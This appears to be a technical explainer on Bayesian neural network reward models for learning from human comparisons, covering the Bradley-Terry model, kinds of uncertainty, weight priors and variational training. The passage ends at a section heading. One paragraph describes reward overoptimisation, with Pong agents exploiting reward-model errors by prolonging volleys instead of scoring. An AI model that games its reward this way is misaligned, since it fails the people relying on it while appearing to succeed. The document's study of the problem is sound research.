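# Bayesian neural network reward models: variational training and the use of their uncertainty in learning from human feedback

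## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a behaviour or an answer to predict which of two options a person would prefer. Developers train such models for tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. In a Bayesian neural network reward model, every weight (an adjustable number that helps determine the network's output) has a probability distribution instead of one fixed value. The model therefore produces a range of plausible scores, and a wide range means that the training data do not determine the score precisely. Nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights for a network of useful size, so developers usually fit a simpler one using an optimisation method called variational inference.

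Bayesian neural networks are rarely used as reward models in practice. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that express uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant approach, in which researchers train several networks separately and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Both approaches build on the ordinary reward model, which learns from human comparisons.

### The feedback loop

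In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a task like scrambling an egg has no score, and a hand-written reward can easily favor something slightly different from what its author wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from human feedback.

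*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that trains a policy and a reward model in parallel. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its total score from the reward model. Meanwhile, in each comparison, or query, a person sees two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, marks them as equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the policy then learns from the revised scores.

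The experiments needed fairly little human time, which is the scarce input. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 answers per game and the results were more mixed. They also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward, using 900 answers in less than an hour. The human-feedback results on the standard tasks come from a single run each, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

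Comparisons need to be collected throughout training because the policy keeps changing. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy soon moved on to behaviour the comparisons did not cover. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so volleys went on indefinitely. This is an early case of reward overoptimisation, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while its true quality stalls or falls.

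The loop differs slightly for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

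In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the appeal of reward modeling as a division of labour in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. The person only has to judge outcomes. This relies on their explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

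Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent absolute scores. A comparison yields only a choice, though, and the reward model has to output a number. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It gives every option a positive strength, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength of an option is e raised to the power of its reward r, the formula becomes

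P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a person who perceives each option's reward plus some random noise and picks the option with the larger sum. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. Under this model, people answer erratically when the two rewards are close and reliably when they are far apart.

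A clip of behaviour is a sequence of observations and actions, and the reward model scores each step. Christiano and colleagues add up the scores over the clip and put the sums into the same formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ r(step t of A) − Σ r(step t of B) ).

Adding up the rewards in a clip without discounting assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip good things happen. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however much the clips' total rewards differ. With this correction, the predicted probability that the person prefers a given clip stays between 5% and 95%.

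Training then adjusts the weights, written θ, until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

If the model scores the chosen option 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the model has the order wrong by 2 points, it is 2.13. An answer of a tie counts as half an answer for each option. Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to all the answers together. Training produces one best set of weights, and the reward model then gives each option a single score.

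### What one set of weights leaves out

Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function maximises the likelihood. One reason is that the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to an average of zero.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, but that it is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. A constant shift is harmless in this sense when a person compares whole answers to one prompt. With summed rewards, adding a constant at every step still leaves comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but it can change whether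 continuing is worthwhile in a task that the agent can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains small decision problems in which two reward functions produce identical preferences under the summed-reward model but have different best actions. In experiments for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers added 50 segment pairs with artificial labels to each dataset to compensate for this kind of ambiguity.

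A more ordinary ambiguity comes from having too few comparisons of the right sort. Suppose eight people each compare two summaries of a news story. In every pair, one summary has one more correct fact than the other and is also 100 words longer, and seven of the eight people choose it. Let the reward be

r = a × (number of correct facts) + b × (length in hundreds of words).

In every pair the favoured summary leads by a + b, so the model predicts that people choose it with probability σ(a + b). The best fit to seven out of eight is a + b = 1.95, and any a and b with that sum fit equally well. Take two of them, and a new pair in which summary X has one more correct fact while summary Y is 100 words longer:

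| Reward function | a | b | Predicted choice of the favoured summary (training pairs) | Predicted choice of X over Y (new pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts count | 1.95 | 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Length counts | 0 | 1.95 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The two functions have the same loss on all the data but rank the new pair in opposite orders. Plain gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts at every step, because both features differ by one unit in every training pair. The difference a − b, which alone determines the prediction for the new pair, therefore keeps its starting value. If a and b both start at zero, the model predicts 50% for X. If they start elsewhere, it may predict 80% or 20%, and nothing in the output shows that the number came from the starting point rather than from people's comparisons. A reward network has far more weights than this example, so there are more ways for its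 predictions to depend on their starting values.

### Probability, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

The remedy in Bayesian statistics is to keep all the reward functions that fit, each with a probability. The **prior**, p(θ), is the distribution over the weights before any data. The **likelihood**, p(D | θ), is the probability of the recorded answers D if the weights were θ, and for a reward model it is a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities, one for each comparison. **Bayes' rule** combines them:

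p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The left-hand side is the **posterior**, the distribution over the weights given the data. The denominator p(D) is the **evidence**, the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. This average is easy to compute for two candidates, but for a neural network it runs over every possible setting of the weights.

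In the example, the two reward functions in the table each start with a prior probability of one half. The eight comparisons have the same likelihood under both, so the posterior is still one half each. A ninth person then sees X and Y and picks X. The likelihood of that answer is 0.875 if facts count and 0.125 if length counts. The evidence is 0.5, so the posterior moves to 87.5% for facts and 12.5% for length. This comparison is more informative than the first eight together because the two reward functions predict different answers to it.

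**Entropy**, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is largest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The entropy over the two candidates was 1 bit before the ninth answer and is 0.54 bits after it. The **KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence**, Σ q log(q/p), measures how far one distribution q is from another, p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. It is 0.46 bits when q is the new posterior and p is the prior, and 0.60 bits when they are swapped.

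Uncertainty about a person's next answer has two sources. **Aleatoric uncertainty** is randomness in the answer that would remain even if the reward function were known. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of knowledge about the reward function, and more data could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from too little data to be confident in the estimate.

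The appendix to *RewardUQ* applies the same split to comparisons. The entropy of the predicted answer is the sum of an epistemic part and an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy that remains once the weights are fixed. Before the ninth person answers, the two candidates together predict 50% for X, which is 1 bit of entropy. Either candidate alone would leave 0.54 bits, so 0.54 bits are aleatoric and the other 0.46 are epistemic. If the model were instead certain that the population values a fact and 100 words equally, it would again predict 50%, with 1 bit of entropy, but all of it would be aleatoric, and the model would learn nothing from asking more people.

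An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish these cases because, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains, a predictor that uses a single hypothesis represents only aleatoric uncertainty. A posterior represents both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), uncertainty about parameters vanishes with enough data when the model is well specified. A reward model is well specified if some setting of its weights matches how people answer. But if people do not choose in the Bradley-Terry way, the posterior can become narrow around the wrong reward function.

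### What researchers hoped for in 2018

Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to provide uncertainty estimates, and expected two benefits. During training, the estimates could help automate the choice of questions, so that people give feedback where it is most informative. When uncertainty is large, for instance on inputs unlike the training data, the agent could defer to a person or act cautiously. They suggested Bayesian methods for separating epistemic from irreducible uncertainty, which matters for choosing questions, but said ensembles were then "a very strong baseline".

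They were much less sure about the second benefit, handling unfamiliar inputs reliably, which they wrote would require "higher quality uncertainty estimates than current deep learning techniques can provide". This doubt matters because a policy in training keeps moving towards behaviour that nobody has compared yet, and uncertainty estimates are of little use as a warning if they fail on such behaviour.

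That judgement was about the techniques of 2018. Researchers have since tried both uses with reward models for language models, but *RewardUQ* reports that most of these studies adopted a single method of estimating uncertainty without systematically checking the quality of its estimates.

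## A reward network whose weights are random variables

A Bayesian reward network has the same architecture as an ordinary reward model and the same Bradley-Terry link between rewards and answers. Only the treatment of its weights differs. Write w for the full list of weights (θ in the formulas above) and r_w(x) for the reward that the network assigns to item x when its weights equal w. An item is a clip of behaviour or an answer to a prompt. The data D consist of n comparisons, and in comparison i a person chose item a_i over item b_i. The model then consists of a prior p(w), usually an independent Gaussian with mean zero for every weight, and the likelihood

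p(D | w) = ∏ σ( r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i) ).

Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior

p(w | D) = p(w) ∏ σ( r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i) ) / p(D).

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents one of the few published reward models that follow this definition for the whole network. The model, used for small grid-world tasks, has a Gaussian distribution over all its weights and biases. It predicts preferences from rewards summed over each clip, as above.

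### From weights to rewards and preferences

The weights themselves are of little interest. What a developer wants from the posterior is a prediction, and there are three kinds:

- The reward of one item x. Its predictive distribution is the distribution of r_w(x) when w follows the posterior.
- The reward difference between two items, r_w(A) − r_w(B), which also has a distribution under the posterior.
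- The preference, meaning the probability that a person picks A over B. This is the average of σ( r_w(A) − r_w(B) ) over the posterior.

A single draw of w sets every weight in the network, and so the reward for every possible item. Each sample from the posterior is therefore an ordinary reward model. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes averaging over the posterior as equivalent to using an infinite ensemble of networks. In practice the average has to be approximated with a few draws, and Chen and colleagues use ten.

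To predict a preference between A and B, one draws several sets of weights, computes both rewards with each set, passes each difference through σ, and averages the results. Both rewards must use the same draw because they usually rise and fall together from one draw to the next, and separate draws would destroy that correlation.

In the previous section's example, the reward was a × facts + b × length, and the eight comparisons determined only the sum a + b. If a and b have independent N(0, 1) priors (Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1), their sum and difference are also independent. The likelihood depends only on the sum, so the posterior for a − b is the same as its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. In the new pair, one summary has an extra fact and the other is 100 words longer. The sampled reward functions give an average preference probability of 50% for this pair, and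 the central 95% of draws range from about 6% to 94%. Gradient descent gave one number that depended on the starting point, whereas the posterior gives a wide range, which is appropriate because the comparisons contain no information about this pair.

Sampled reward functions tend to agree near the comparisons and disagree elsewhere. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) describes the same pattern in models that predict steering angles, where many hypotheses match the true angle on the road but differ off the road, where there are no recordings.

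### One weight and one comparison

The simplest case has a single weight. Each item has one feature x, the reward is r(x) = wx, and the prior on w is N(0, 1). If a person compares two items whose features differ by 1 and chooses the one with the larger feature, the likelihood of that choice is σ(w).

The evidence is the average of σ(w) over the prior. Since σ(w) + σ(−w) = 1 and the prior gives w and −w equal density, the average is exactly 1/2. This makes sense, because before the answer nothing favoured either item. The posterior density is then

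p(w | D) = 2 σ(w) φ(w),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The factor 2σ(w) raises the density for positive w and lowers it for negative w.

By the same symmetry, the average of w² is 1 under the posterior, as it is under the prior. The posterior mean has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives 0.41. The variance is therefore 1 − 0.41² = 0.83, and the standard deviation is 0.91. One answer moves the mean by less than half a prior standard deviation and reduces the standard deviation by only 9%. The probability that w is positive, meaning that people favour the larger feature, rises from 50% to 67%.

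Maximum likelihood fits the same data with an infinite weight, because σ(w) keeps rising as w grows. The fitted model then predicts that everybody will always choose the larger feature. Adding the logarithm of the prior to the objective prevents this and gives a single best weight of 0.40. Blundell and colleagues note that using a Gaussian prior this way is the same as weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights. Many ordinary reward models therefore already include the prior, but not the spread around the best weight.

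That spread changes predictions, especially for pairs unlike the training pair. For another pair with a gap of 1, averaging over the posterior gives a preference of 59%, and using only the mean weight gives 60%. For a pair with a gap of 3, the same two methods give 65% and 78%. The reward difference for this pair has a standard deviation of 2.7, and a fair share of the posterior predicts the opposite choice.

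### Rewards have no natural zero

Comparisons don't determine the zero of the reward scale, as the previous section explained. This does little harm in an ordinary reward model, but in a Bayesian model the arbitrary zero adds variance.

Suppose the network's last step adds a bias b to every item's reward, and b is independent of the other weights under the prior. The bias cancels in the difference between any two rewards, so the likelihood of the comparisons does not depend on it. The posterior of b therefore equals its prior no matter how many comparisons are collected, and the variance of each item's reward always includes the prior variance of b.

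Take two items, A and B, whose rewards each have standard deviation 1 and have correlation 0.98. A shared bias with variance 0.98, plus an independent part with variance 0.02 for each item, would produce this. Then

Var( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04,

and the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.2. If the mean difference is 0.5, it lies 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and under a Gaussian posterior the probability that A has the higher reward is over 99%. Someone who looked at the two rewards separately would see ranges that overlap almost completely and conclude that the data cannot rank the items. With separate weight draws for A and B, the standard deviation of the difference would come out as 1.41, seven times too large.

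For language models, the constant can change from prompt to prompt, since people normally compare answers to the same prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write it as C(x), where x is the prompt, and point out that the median or minimum over several reward models is meaningless if each model has a different C(x). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that neural Bradley-Terry models can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant. It also studies comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would tie the prompts' constants together, leaving a single constant for the whole function.

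The effect is large in practice, at least in ensembles. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and measured how much their scores varied, on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance over the inputs in each of four test sets.

| Test set | Variance of the preferred answer's reward | Variance of the reward difference |
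|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The ten models' individual rewards vary more on reasoning than on chat, but the differences between rewards are nearly identical across models on reasoning and vary most on chat. These figures describe an ensemble and are not the variances of a Bayesian posterior, but an additive constant in the reward cancels from the differences in both cases.

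Which variance to compute should therefore depend on how it will be used. Chen and colleagues, for example, use the standard deviation of a single clip's predicted reward to set an interval for estimating the clip's place in a ranking. Uncertainty about an offset shared by all clips would widen that interval without making the clip's rank less certain, so the spread of the differences between its predicted reward and those of the clips already ranked would be a better guide.

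The zero point of the reward can be set in several ways. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls their average towards zero. One can also pick a reference answer for each prompt and, within each sampled reward function, subtract its reward from the reward of every answer. The reference then has reward zero in every sample, and the variance of any other answer's reward is the variance of the difference between its original reward and the reference's.

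### What a Gaussian prior on the weights implies

In the one-weight case, a vague prior on the weight w amounts to a strong assumption about people's answers. If w is drawn from N(0, 1), a pair with a feature gap of 1 has a preference probability between 12% and 88% in 95% of draws, which seems a reasonable guess about people. With a standard deviation of 10, a natural choice for expressing more ignorance about w, 77% of draws imply that at least 95 people in 100 would choose the same item.

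In a deep network this translation becomes much harder. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* and most later work choose priors that treat the weights as independent, by default an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance for every weight. The architecture is also part of the prior, because the same distribution over weights induces a different distribution over functions when only the activation function (the non-linear step between layers) changes, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes.

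Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, drew networks with two, four and eight layers from an N(0, 1) prior and plotted the functions. As depth increased, the functions flattened into horizontal lines. A flat reward function gives all items the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every comparison. Draws can still differ in the height of the line, but comparisons cannot reveal this height because they depend only on differences in reward. A deep reward network with this prior could therefore have high variance in its rewards before training but hardly any in its preferences.

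*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports a related fault in an image classifier. A typical network drawn from an N(0, 1) prior put high probability on the same few classes for every image. Predictions averaged over many draws looked close to uniform, which hid the problem. Nobody seems to have run the same check on a reward network, though it takes little compute. It would involve drawing weights from the prior, scoring some real pairs of answers, and seeing whether the implied preferences are plausible.

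The standard Gaussian prior also restricts the length of the weight vector far more than its bell shape suggests. With a million weights, nearly all draws have a length within 2 or 3 units of 1,000. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) warns that this restriction rarely reflects useful knowledge and can severely bias the posterior.

In one case, a Gaussian prior on the weights gives a simple prior on the rewards. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) describes a theorem by Radford Neal: as the single hidden layer of a network with independent Gaussian weights grows wider, the network's output converges to a Gaussian process, whose values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If a reward network of this kind is very wide, the prior on any reward difference is therefore approximately Gaussian, with a variance that depends on how similar the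 network's architecture makes the two items. Real reward models are deep and finite, so this result is at best a guide.

Some researchers prefer to specify the prior in terms of functions. Tran and colleagues tune the weight prior until the functions it generates resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for approximate Bayesian inference, calls a good prior on the weights "virtually impossible" to formulate because the weights have no interpretation. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) also treats the choice of prior as an open question, and mostly uses an isotropic Gaussian. A prior on functions is attractive for reward models because a developer can say how large a reward difference between two typical answers is plausible, but not how large an individual weight should be.

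### Many weights, one reward function

Even a good prior and plenty of data leave the posterior over weights with a complicated shape. Consider a reward network with one input and two hidden units,

r(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁x) + v₂ max(0, u₂x).

With u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = −1, the network computes r(x) = x. Swapping the two hidden units gives u₁ = v₁ = −1 and u₂ = v₂ = 1, a different point in weight space with the same reward function. The likelihood and an independent Gaussian prior are each the same at both points, so the posterior density is too. Halfway between them, all four weights are zero, so every reward is zero. Averaging two good weight settings can therefore produce a useless network, which matters later for approximations built around a single peak.

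A hidden layer with M units has M! equivalent orderings. For 20 units that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) notes that each hidden layer multiplies the total by its own factor. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained 10,000 copies of a classifier with two hidden units and plotted the output weights. The plot showed the main peak twice, as mirror images.

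Units of this type also have a scaling symmetry, so multiplying u₁ by 2 and halving v₁ leaves the function unchanged. The Gaussian prior does distinguish between these versions, because it favours small squared weights. It gives the pair (2, 0.5) only about a third of the density of (1, 1). The rescaled versions therefore form a continuous ridge that slopes down on both sides of its highest point.

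*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) examines the posterior over the weights of a network with one hidden layer when the data are unlimited. If the network has exactly as many hidden units, M, as the true function requires, the posterior shrinks to the M! permutations of one weight setting. If it has more, several units can share the work of one in any proportions, so the posterior stays spread over a continuum of weights. In both cases, the function the network computes has zero posterior variance. Large posterior variance in the weights is therefore not evidence of uncertainty about the rewards.

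Symmetries and the additive constant affect predictions differently. Swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the rewards, so it cannot distort a predictive distribution. The additive constant inflates the variance of individual rewards because it can shift all of them without changing the preferences.

### Why nobody can compute the exact posterior

The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to evaluate for any given w: run the network on all the compared items and multiply the probabilities. The trouble is the denominator,

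p(D) = ∫ p(w) ∏ σ( r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i) ) dw,

which integrates over all the weights at once. In the one-weight example symmetry supplied the answer. In general a product of logistic functions of a network's outputs has no closed-form integral against a Gaussian, and numerical integration fails because of the number of weights. A grid with 100 values per weight needs 100 evaluations for one weight, 10²⁰ for ten, and a useful network has millions.

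Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior does not work either, because the integral depends almost entirely on reward functions that predict the comparisons much better than chance, and random draws practically never include one. With 1,000 comparisons, a reward function that predicts 50% for everything has a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁰¹, while one that typically gives the observed answers a probability of 70% has a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. The predictive distributions are integrals over the same space, weighted by the posterior, so they are intractable too.

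Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the denominator because they need only the numerator to move through weight space and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They work well when there are few weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses a Bradley-Terry likelihood and samples the posterior of a short vector that represents how much a given user cares about each of several reward dimensions. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) start from a deep reward network for Atari games, freeze everything except the last layer, and sample only that layer's weights. The reward is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and generating 100,000 reward functions took about five minutes on a laptop. However, the samples contain no uncertainty about the features themselves.

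Laurent and colleagues note that an earlier team needed 512 of Google's TPU chips to accurately sample all the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. A reward model built on a language model is thousands of times larger, so developers who want a distribution over all its weights have to use an approximation such as variational inference.

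## Fitting the weight distribution by maximising the evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the intractable integral with an optimisation problem. It starts from a family of simple, parameterised distributions q(w) over the weights and looks for the member with the smallest divergence from the posterior, KL(q ‖ p(w | D)). This divergence cannot be evaluated directly because it contains the unknown posterior, but an identity makes it possible to minimise the divergence without evaluating it.

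### The evidence as a bound plus a gap

Bayes' rule holds at every setting of the weights. Taking logarithms and solving for the evidence gives

log p(D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(w | D).

Adding and subtracting log q(w) changes nothing, and the terms regroup as

log p(D) = log p(D | w) − log[ q(w) / p(w) ] + log[ q(w) / p(w | D) ].

Now average both sides over weights drawn from q. The left-hand side contains no weights, so it stays the same. The averages of the two log ratios are KL divergences by definition:

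log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q ‖ p(w) ) + KL( q ‖ p(w | D) ).

The first two terms on the right are the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, so

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL( q ‖ p(w | D) ).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the log evidence. The log evidence depends only on the network, the prior and the data, so changing q to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence from q to the posterior by the same amount. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, use this argument to justify maximising the bound. We can also estimate the ELBO, because it requires only the likelihood, the prior and q.

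If the family contains the exact posterior, the best q closes the gap. Otherwise some gap remains, and the ELBO alone doesn't determine its size, since log p(D) is unknown.

### The bound for comparison data

For a reward model, the likelihood is a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities, so

ELBO(q) = Σ E_q[ log σ( r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i) ) ] − KL( q ‖ p ),

where the sum runs over the n comparisons. The first term is the ordinary reward-model loss with its sign reversed, averaged over weights drawn from q. If it were the whole objective, the best q would put all its probability on the single best-fitting set of weights. The KL term prevents this by penalising a q that moves away from the prior or becomes much narrower than it.

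The one-weight example has a known answer to check this against. There the evidence was exactly 1/2, so the log evidence is −0.693. Numerical integration gives the following values for three Gaussian choices of q:

| q | Expected log-likelihood | KL to the prior | ELBO | Gap to log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior: mean 0, s.d. 1 | −0.806 | 0 | −0.806 | 0.113 |
| Mean 0.41, s.d. 0.91 | −0.601 | 0.092 | −0.693 | 0.0001 |
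| Mean 0.40, s.d. 0.10 | −0.514 | 1.888 | −2.402 | 1.709 |

The second row uses a Gaussian with the exact posterior's mean and standard deviation, and its ELBO nearly equals the log evidence. The third row uses a narrow distribution around the single best weight. It fits the recorded answer best of the three, but its ELBO is far lower than the prior's because one answer does not justify that much confidence. The second row does so well because the posterior here is almost Gaussian. A network's posterior has many peaks, so a single Gaussian cannot match it as closely.

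### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop, the training algorithm of Blundell and colleagues, uses a mean-field Gaussian for q. Each weight w_j has its own mean m_j and standard deviation s_j, and all weights are independent under q. Assuming independence keeps computation low but introduces its own errors.

A scale must be positive, but a gradient step could make it negative. The algorithm therefore trains an unrestricted number ρ_j and computes the scale with the softplus function, s_j = log(1 + e^ρ_j). For example, ρ = 0 gives a scale of 0.69 and ρ = −5 gives 0.0067.

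There is one more obstacle. The ELBO is an average over q, and m and s determine q, so a change in m or s changes the distribution over which one is averaging. The reparameterisation trick removes this difficulty by writing each weight as

w_j = m_j + s_j ε_j, with ε_j drawn from N(0, 1).

The noise ε has a fixed distribution, and the weight is now an ordinary differentiable function of m_j and s_j. One can therefore draw the noise, compute a gradient, and know that the average over many draws is the exact gradient. For a reward model, a training step goes as follows:

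1. Pick a minibatch of B comparisons at random from the n available.
2. Draw ε for every weight and compute w.
3. Score both items in each comparison with this w, and compute the loss L = −(n/B) Σ log σ(d_i), where d_i = r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i).
4. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g_j, the slope of L with respect to w_j. The slope of −log σ(d_i) is −(1 − σ(d_i)) times the slope of d_i, so a comparison that the sampled network already predicts well has little influence.
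5. Add the slopes of the KL term. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation s_p, the total slope is g_j + m_j/s_p² for the mean and g_j ε_j + s_j/s_p² − 1/s_j for the scale. Multiplying the latter by 1/(1 + e^−ρ_j) gives the slope for ρ_j.
6. Move m and ρ a small step against their slopes.

The slopes in step 5 come from the closed form of the KL divergence between two Gaussians,

KL( q ‖ p ) = Σ [ log(s_p / s_j) + (s_j² + m_j²) / (2 s_p²) − 1/2 ],

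summed over the weights. Blundell and colleagues usually estimated this term from the sampled weights instead, as log q(w) − log p(w), because that works for priors with no closed form. Where they could compute both versions, they found neither better.

One step on the one-weight example shows how noisy the procedure is. If q starts equal to the prior, both KL slopes are zero, so the log-likelihood alone determines the step. With ε = 0.5, the log-likelihood has slope 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38 at the sampled weight, so the step raises m. It also raises s, for which the slope is 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19. With ε = −0.5, the step still raises m, but the slope for s is −0.31, so s falls. Averaged over all draws, the slopes are 0.50 for m and −0.21 for s. A single draw can therefore move s in the wrong direction, and s falls to 0.91 only over many steps, as the noise averages out.

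### Both items need the same weight sample

Step 3 scores both items with the same draw of w, as in prediction. The likelihood is the probability of the answer under a single reward function, so if each item had its own draw, the result would no longer be a bound on the evidence.

The previous section's two items have rewards with correlation 0.98. If a person chose the item with the higher mean, using separate draws instead of a shared one raises the expected loss from 0.48 to 0.68, which is about the loss from giving each item a probability of one half.

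If both items in a comparison are scored with the same draw of the weights, the offset common to both cancels, and the KL term correctly keeps the offset's distribution equal to the prior's. Separate draws turn the offset into noise in every comparison, so training reduces the loss by shrinking the offset's scale. The model then ends up with a narrow distribution for the offset, even though the data contain no information about it.

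The same rule applies to every step of a clip and every token of an answer, because a sampled reward function has to score the whole item.

### Reducing the noise in the gradients

Larger minibatches normally make gradients less noisy, but sampled weights limit the benefit. If all B comparisons in a minibatch share one draw of the noise, their errors are correlated. Kingma and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is

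n² [ V/B + C (B − 1)/B ],

where V is the variance of one example's contribution and C is the covariance between two examples. The first part shrinks as B grows, while the second approaches C. They warn that the covariance can dominate even for moderately large minibatches.

Local reparameterisation samples the inputs to the next layer's units instead of the weights. If a unit sums inputs x_i multiplied by independent Gaussian weights with means m_i and variances s_i², the sum is itself Gaussian, with mean Σ x_i m_i and variance Σ x_i² s_i². Drawing this sum separately for each example removes the covariance that arises when examples share a weight sample. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 1,000 random numbers per example, whereas sampling a separate weight matrix for each example would take a million.

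*Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) still samples weights, but gives each example different noise. It draws one noise matrix for the minibatch and, for each example, flips the signs of some entries in a pattern built from two random vectors of +1s and −1s. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so each example's weights are still a valid draw from q. In every network that Wen and colleagues measured, the gradient variance was inversely proportional to the minibatch size, as it would be if each example had fully independent noise. An update takes about twice as much computation as with a single shared draw.

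Both methods need care with comparisons, because software usually passes the two items through the network as separate examples. Standard implementations would then give them different noise, which is the mistake described above. Flipout is easy to fix by using the same sign vectors for both items of a pair and different vectors for different pairs. Local reparameterisation is harder to fix, because the two items' sums must be drawn jointly, with the covariance implied by their shared weights. Its exact form also applies only to fully connected layers that use each weight once per example, whereas a reward model for clips or text reuses its weights at every step or token.

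### Choosing the prior, the initial scales and the number of samples

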